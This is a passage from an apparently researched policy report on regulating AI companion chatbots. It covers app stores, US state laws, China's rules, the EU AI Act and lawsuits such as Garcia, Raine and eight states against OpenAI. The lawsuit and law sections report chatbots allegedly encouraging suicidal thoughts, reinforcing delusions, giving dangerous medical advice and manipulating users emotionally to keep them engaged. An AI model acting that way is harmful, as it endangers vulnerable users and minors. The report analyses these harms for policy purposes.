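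Android owners can install apps from outside Google Play. Since 30 September 2026, Google has required apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand to come from developers whose identity it has verified. The requirement doesn't cover an app's content, but it should make it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name.

A developer can also avoid model suppliers by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run, and hosting it on its own servers. The model may be less capable than the best rented ones, but a companion mainly needs to hold a conversation. A developer that also offered the companion through its own website would depend on neither app stores nor model suppliers, though it would still need a way to take payments or sell advertising.

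The published figures don't show how many people use companions in a browser instead of an app. Appfigures recorded 220 million companion downloads from the two stores by July 2025, including 60 million in the first half of that year, but these counts exclude browser use. Character.AI's total of 20 million users isn't divided between its app and its website. With so many downloads, the stores are probably the main way people get friendly and mildly romantic companions. Both stores ban pornographic companions, so nearly all use of those should happen outside the stores. Many users of the most extreme products may therefore be unaffected when a store refuses to carry a companion.

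The figures are also of little use for understanding China, where Google Play isn't available. Microsoft launched the companion Xiaoice there in 2014 and made it a separate company in 2020. Its operator claims about 660 million users but has never had the number audited.

### What Apple and Google stand to gain

Apple's standard commission in most countries is 30% of what customers spend in an app. Romantic and adult companion apps took $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the app stores would have kept at most about $49 million. That is very little for companies of their size, so the stores have less reason to ignore breaches than Apple had with loot boxes. But the companion market is growing quickly, since companion apps of all kinds took $82 million in the first half of 2025.

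Both companies also sell assistants that compete with the apps they judge. Apple's Siri already refuses to act as a romantic partner, so the 18+ rule doesn't require Apple to change it. That makes Apple less open to the accusation it faced over its tracking prompt, that it favoured itself. But Siri is available from age 13, and a rival assistant that added a romantic character might have to carry an 18+ rating. Tech Times UK reports that the rating applies even if romance is only a small part of an app. But Apple's guidelines also let an app offer chatbots that exceed the app's own age rating if it restricts them by age. Apple hasn't explained how the two rules fit together.

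If a single romantic character makes the whole app 18+, the rule will affect general assistants more than companion specialists. Replika would lose some teenagers, but xAI could lose those who use Grok for homework, unless it moved Ani to a separate app. Other assistant makers would then have a reason not to copy Ani, and people who wanted a companion would have to look for one.

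## Laws and lawsuits on human-like chatbots

A state can act against any company that serves its residents, including one that never joined an industry agreement and sells companions through its own website, where app stores can't block them. By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Other states may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states.

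Most of these laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Fewer restrict how the machine may behave, and those that do mainly protect children. The table sets out the American, Chinese and European rules closest to the norm.

| Law | What it requires | Whom it protects | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law | A notice to known minors, and to other users if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | All users | Already in force |
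| Washington's law | A notice, and measures to stop claims to be human | All users | 1 January 2027 |
| New York's October 2026 law | No suggestion that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | Under-18s, and anyone who hasn't passed an age check | 1 January 2027 |
| California's 2026 law | Measures to stop claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Under-18s, or everyone if the company doesn't establish ages | 1 July 2027 |
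| China's Interim Measures | A notice, no fostering of dependence, and no virtual partners for minors | All users, with stricter rules for minors | 15 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A notice | All users | 2 August 2026 |

### Notices and claims to be human

All twelve state laws require some notice that the chatbot is an AI, but they differ on when it must appear. California's *SB 243*, passed in 2025, requires a company to tell any user it knows to be a minor, but other users only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. The company behind Ani, a cartoon character inside an AI app, might therefore never have to tell adults that she is an AI. Washington requires a notice at the start of every conversation and at least every three hours after that, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

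Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has similarly required chatbot providers to disclose that their products aren't human, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Providers don't have to do so where this is already obvious. The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this is likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that begs a grieving user not to cancel might come close to breaking this ban, but a regulator would also have to prove that significant harm was likely.

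A companion company can easily display the notice "This is an AI" above a message in which its character claims to have cried all night. The notice may not change users' impressions much. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, most people rated a chatbot as conscious even though it never pretended to be human.

Washington also restricts design, under a law its governor signed on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their companions from "claiming to be human", even when a user asks, and from producing anything that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. The rule protects adults too, whereas several other states have such a rule only for minors. Users can sue for damages.

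But the notice states only that the chatbot is artificial and not human. A chatbot can say "I'm an AI, and I missed you" without contradicting it, so the law probably still allows chatbots to claim loneliness, at least with adults. Washington and Oregon also restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, which California's 2025 law did not, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Washington exempts general virtual assistants, while five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation.

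Connecticut's rule for minors is stricter in another way. Most states require reasonable measures, so a company that tried hard and failed may still have complied. Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A cautious company might keep minors out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a 2025 California bill that proposed a similar ban, but the bill didn't become law.

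### New York's list of unsafe features

New York has come closest to writing the norm into law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, nine weeks before it takes effect. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not offer to under-18s. Some concern suicide, drugs, secrecy and sexual material. Others concern personality, and under these a chatbot may not:

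- suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions"
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- present anything as its own opinion or as an emotional appeal, even if the user asked for it
- flatter the user
- ask about the user's emotions unprompted
- use personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
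- mislead minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature".

The law covers any generative AI that holds a conversation and adapts its replies, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts customer service bots, systems that businesses use internally, and research or technical tools that can't discuss anything else.

New York's law is much stricter than anything Suleyman proposed. He would keep memory and a supportive personality, but under the law a chatbot couldn't remind a child of a nut allergy the child had mentioned the day before. OpenAI approves of the reply "It means a lot", but it may be illegal for a chatbot to say that to a 15-year-old in New York. A history exercise in which pupils question a chatbot playing Julius Caesar may also be illegal, because the chatbot would be playing a human.

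Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, thinks several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined. She told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her concern is well founded, because Ibrahim and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a chatbot had claimed emotions, and New York forbids chatbots from even suggesting they have them. The law also defines deception by its effect on minors who may be "credulous and unthinking", so the state wouldn't have to show that an average teenager would be fooled.

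The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo on an earlier draft, objected that the bill would cover educational and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The Council represents companies that would have to comply, but its objection still partly applies to the final exemptions, because a homework assistant that can also chat about football isn't exempt. The attorney general can write more detailed rules, which might show companies what the law allows, as published rulings do for the British drinks code.

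The law also favors one side in the dispute between Suleyman and Anthropic. It describes AI as "non-sentient", which treats the question of consciousness as settled, at least in answers to children. A strict official could call it misleading for OpenAI's models to give an uncertain answer. A company that disagrees with the law's description may therefore have to give children in New York an answer it doesn't believe.

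### Penalties and age checks in New York

The attorney general can ask a court for up to $25,000 per violation, the profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. According to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, a court could also shut a chatbot down. The law gives parents no right to sue.

It doesn't define whether one violation means one message, one conversation or one child, which could make an enormous difference to the total penalty. At the maximum penalty, 4,800 violations would cost a companion company that earns $10 million a month from subscriptions a year's income. A court might impose far less, but the potential loss is greater than almost any commercial gain from selling emotional chatbots to New York's teenagers.

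The age checks may affect more people than the penalties do. A company can offer the forbidden features only to users it has verified are adults, and a user's own statement of age isn't enough. The company must offer more than one method of verification, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or that lets the user remain anonymous to the company. An adult who refuses every method gets the version meant for children.

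### California's child safety audits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law with a similar aim, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025. From 1 July 2027 companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). They must also try to prevent it from simulating romance, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

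The word "claiming" makes this rule narrower than New York's. A chatbot does not claim to be conscious when it tells a child it doesn't know whether it is, so OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their positions. "I'm glad that helped" is still a borderline case.

By default, a child's chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies that don't establish users' ages must treat every user as a child. The law also removes the 2025 law's special duties towards users known to be minors, apparently from 1 January 2027. The new duties begin six months later, so children may have less protection in between.

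Companies must hire an outside auditor to check their compliance by 1 January 2029, or before releasing their first chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. They must send the state's attorney general a summary and publish a shorter one. An audit should help detect quiet breaches like those Xiao and Lund found in games with loot boxes, because the auditor sees internal records that other outsiders can't.

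However, companies with annual revenue under $500 million do not need an audit until 2032. Specialist companion makers will almost certainly be exempt, because the whole market for romantic and adult companion apps is probably worth less than that. The first audits will cover companies the size of OpenAI and Google, which are less likely to sell a chatbot that claims to suffer.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if the distress was serious.

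CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, reports that Newsom also signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16. Because the moratorium bans the whole category, an inspector can enforce it without reading any conversations.

### China's Interim Measures

China regulates AI companions for adults as well. Five government bodies issued its Interim Measures on 10 April 2026. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) explains them article by article. These limits matter because the draft's definition could have covered nearly every public chatbot, as *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What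 It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) pointed out.

Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. They may not foster emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships, or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact.

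The Measures don't specifically forbid a chatbot to claim feelings. "Don't leave me" could count as manipulation, while "I was lonely today" might be acceptable unless it made the user dependent. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), an official account, reports that the government encourages companies to develop AI companions for elderly people and for childcare.

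In China, a company must assess its chatbot's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when the chatbot reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores there must check that the company has done this before they list the app. Elsewhere, Apple and Google can mostly choose whether to police companion apps.

The highest fine is small, at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and applies to violations that harm someone's life or health. That is little more than the maximum fine for one violation in New York. The authorities can also stop a company from registering new users or order it to close the service, which would cost a large company far more.

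At least one company seems to have withdrawn companions altogether. *The Grief Nobody Counted* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, relays an interview by the news site Rest of World with a 21-year-old student. Her boyfriend of more than a year, a character in ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, disappeared on 15 July. The post says users had ten days' notice. This is second-hand evidence about one user and can't show how many people lost a companion. But the student was an adult, and the Measures don't ban virtual partners for adults. If the account is right, ByteDance removed more than the law required, as Itch.io did when payment companies pressured it. Bye and Kuhlmann's objection that restrictions hurt people who understand what they are talking to applies strongly to cases like hers.

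### Lawsuits over deaths

The first families to sue could not rely on any of these laws, so they used older law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products and careless conduct.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a Florida teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI and Google. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers argued that the app was defective because its characters presented themselves as real people, with cues such as typing indicators.

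In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The companies later settled, as Singer and Sheehan report, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns an assistant rather than a companion. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued over his death, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They blame ChatGPT's memory, its imitation of human empathy and its tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The claim that ChatGPT caused his death was still an allegation when Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported on New York's bill in 2026. The case's clearest effect so far has been on legislation. Alex Bores, a sponsor of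 the New York bill, cited Raine's death, and California named its law after Raine.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend".

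The states are suing under consumer protection law and want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The cases are at an early stage, but states have recently used similar law successfully. Meta had just agreed to settle claims over children's safety on its social networks, for up to $17 billion according to CalMatters and $18 billion according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Meta also agreed to product changes, such as not sending children notifications during school hours.

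### Liability for a design or for an injury

In a product case like *Garcia* or *Raine*, the fault is in the chatbot's design, but the company pays only if someone can prove that the design caused an injury. A companion chatbot could tell a million adults that it misses them, and the company would not be liable until one of them was harmed. Suppose these claims of affection bring in $50 million a year and lead to one $10 million settlement a year. The company would let the chatbot keep making them and treat the settlements as a business expense.

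The states' cases don't depend on a death in the same way, because consumer protection law covers misleading or unfair conduct. But part of the deception the states allege is OpenAI's own statement that ChatGPT is safe. Bird said the company was "lying to Iowans". A companion maker that honestly advertised its product as intense and habit-forming might be harder to sue for deception. New York's law, by contrast, makes it a violation to offer the feature to a child, even if nobody is hurt.

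The companies facing these suits also aren't consistently the defectors. OpenAI tells its models not to pretend to have feelings, yet it is the only company the eight states sued. xAI, which sells a chatbot that plays a possessive girlfriend, is not a defendant in those cases. The features that the *Raine* plaintiffs blame include memory, which Suleyman would keep. The suits follow alleged injuries, and a product with over a billion users will be involved in more such injuries than a niche companion.

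Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products after the first lawsuits. Character.AI banned minors from its chatbots, as Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) notes. OpenAI introduced parental controls, break reminders and, in August 2026, ChatGPT for Teens. Legislators and reporters were pressing both companies at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. These changes concern who may use a chatbot, for how long, or how it treats teenagers, and none required companion makers to stop selling adults chatbots that claim to feel affection.

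### Free-speech challenges

*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the ruling that protected violent games, is probably the greatest legal threat to the New York law. California lost that case even though its law protected only minors. New York's law expressly covers fictional characters, so an AI company could face a penalty if its chatbot plays Sherlock Holmes and says he is bored. A publisher can sell a Holmes novel or game, even to a child.

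A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In *Garcia*, Conway declined to treat them as protected speech at that early stage, and the case settled before a higher court could review her decision. If another court disagreed with her, New York would need strong evidence of harm, which California lacked in *Brown*. A few deaths and many lawsuits are more alarming than anything California could show about games, but they don't establish that a chatbot saying "I'm happy for you" harms children. Figures on use don't establish this either. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Rand study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That shows how many might be affected, and some may have been helped.

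The state's best argument is that it is preventing deception, since a child may believe that the chatbot cares. This argument works well when a chatbot pleads with a user not to cancel a subscription, because the plea resembles advertising. But courts can strike down advertising rules too, as in *44 Liquormart*. The argument is weaker when the chatbot plays a character in a story that the child knows is made up.

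New York's vague terms add to the risk, as California's did in *Brown*. California's new rule on claims is narrower, and a plain notice that the chatbot is a machine should be the easiest to defend. Under both states' chatbot laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. A court could therefore strike down New York's ban on opinions without affecting its ban on claiming to be human.

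### Federal moves against state laws

Congress could override all the state laws or replace them with a national one. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and the same order said that the administration's proposal for a federal law should not override state child-safety rules.

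Both parties also support such rules. Democratic governors signed the New York and California laws, while seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has introduced a bipartisan bill to protect children from what he calls predatory chatbots, according to Singer and Sheehan. An attempt to abolish these laws would be unpopular with many of the politicians whose votes it would need.

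Lobbying in the states may be the more immediate threat. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, claims that the industry "killed or gutted chatbot safety bills in state after state" that year. The group has an interest in presenting the industry this way. OpenAI supported California's law and told the eight states that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". An adherent in the ten-firm example would want the same thing, because a law that binds every company stops rivals from profiting from the adherent's restraint.

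A state law that barred companion chatbots from claiming to suffer when talking to adults would be harder to defend than one protecting children. Trump's exception for child safety wouldn't cover it, and courts would be less willing to protect adults from speech they had chosen to hear.

### What remains voluntary

From 2027, a company that lets a chatbot claim human emotions to a child in New York will be breaking the law, whatever its competitors have agreed. The law will largely replace the voluntary norm for children there and, from July, in California. Both states regulate whoever provides the chatbot to the user, so their laws also cover developers who rent a model from someone else, whom the industry's promise would have missed. Global Privacy Control showed how much difference a legal duty can make when companies have ignored a voluntary signal.

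American adults have much less protection. They get notices and, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* and similar laws elsewhere, a referral to crisis services if they mention suicide. Washington also bars chatbots from claiming to be human. None of these laws stops xAI from selling Ani to an adult who has passed an age check. New York has in effect adopted a content rule under which chatbots may claim feelings only to adults. Age checks might even make selling such chatbots to adults more respectable, as the M rating did for violent games.

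The age rules may still lead companies to limit human-like design for adults, but mainly companies that would lose little by doing so. A company can avoid checking ages in New York or California by giving everyone the children's version. An assistant maker that gains little from a chatbot that claims to have feelings might apply at least some of the children's rules to everyone, although removing memory for all users would be a large loss. A companion maker will instead check ages to keep its adult customers.

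A threat to extend the law to adults could give companion makers a reason to limit human-like design voluntarily. By Dawson and Segerson's reasoning, the threat would work only if companies believed that restraint could prevent the extension. New York's example is discouraging because the state acted even though most assistant makers were already training their chatbots not to claim feelings. No legislature has offered to refrain from regulating companion chatbots for adults in return for a voluntary code.
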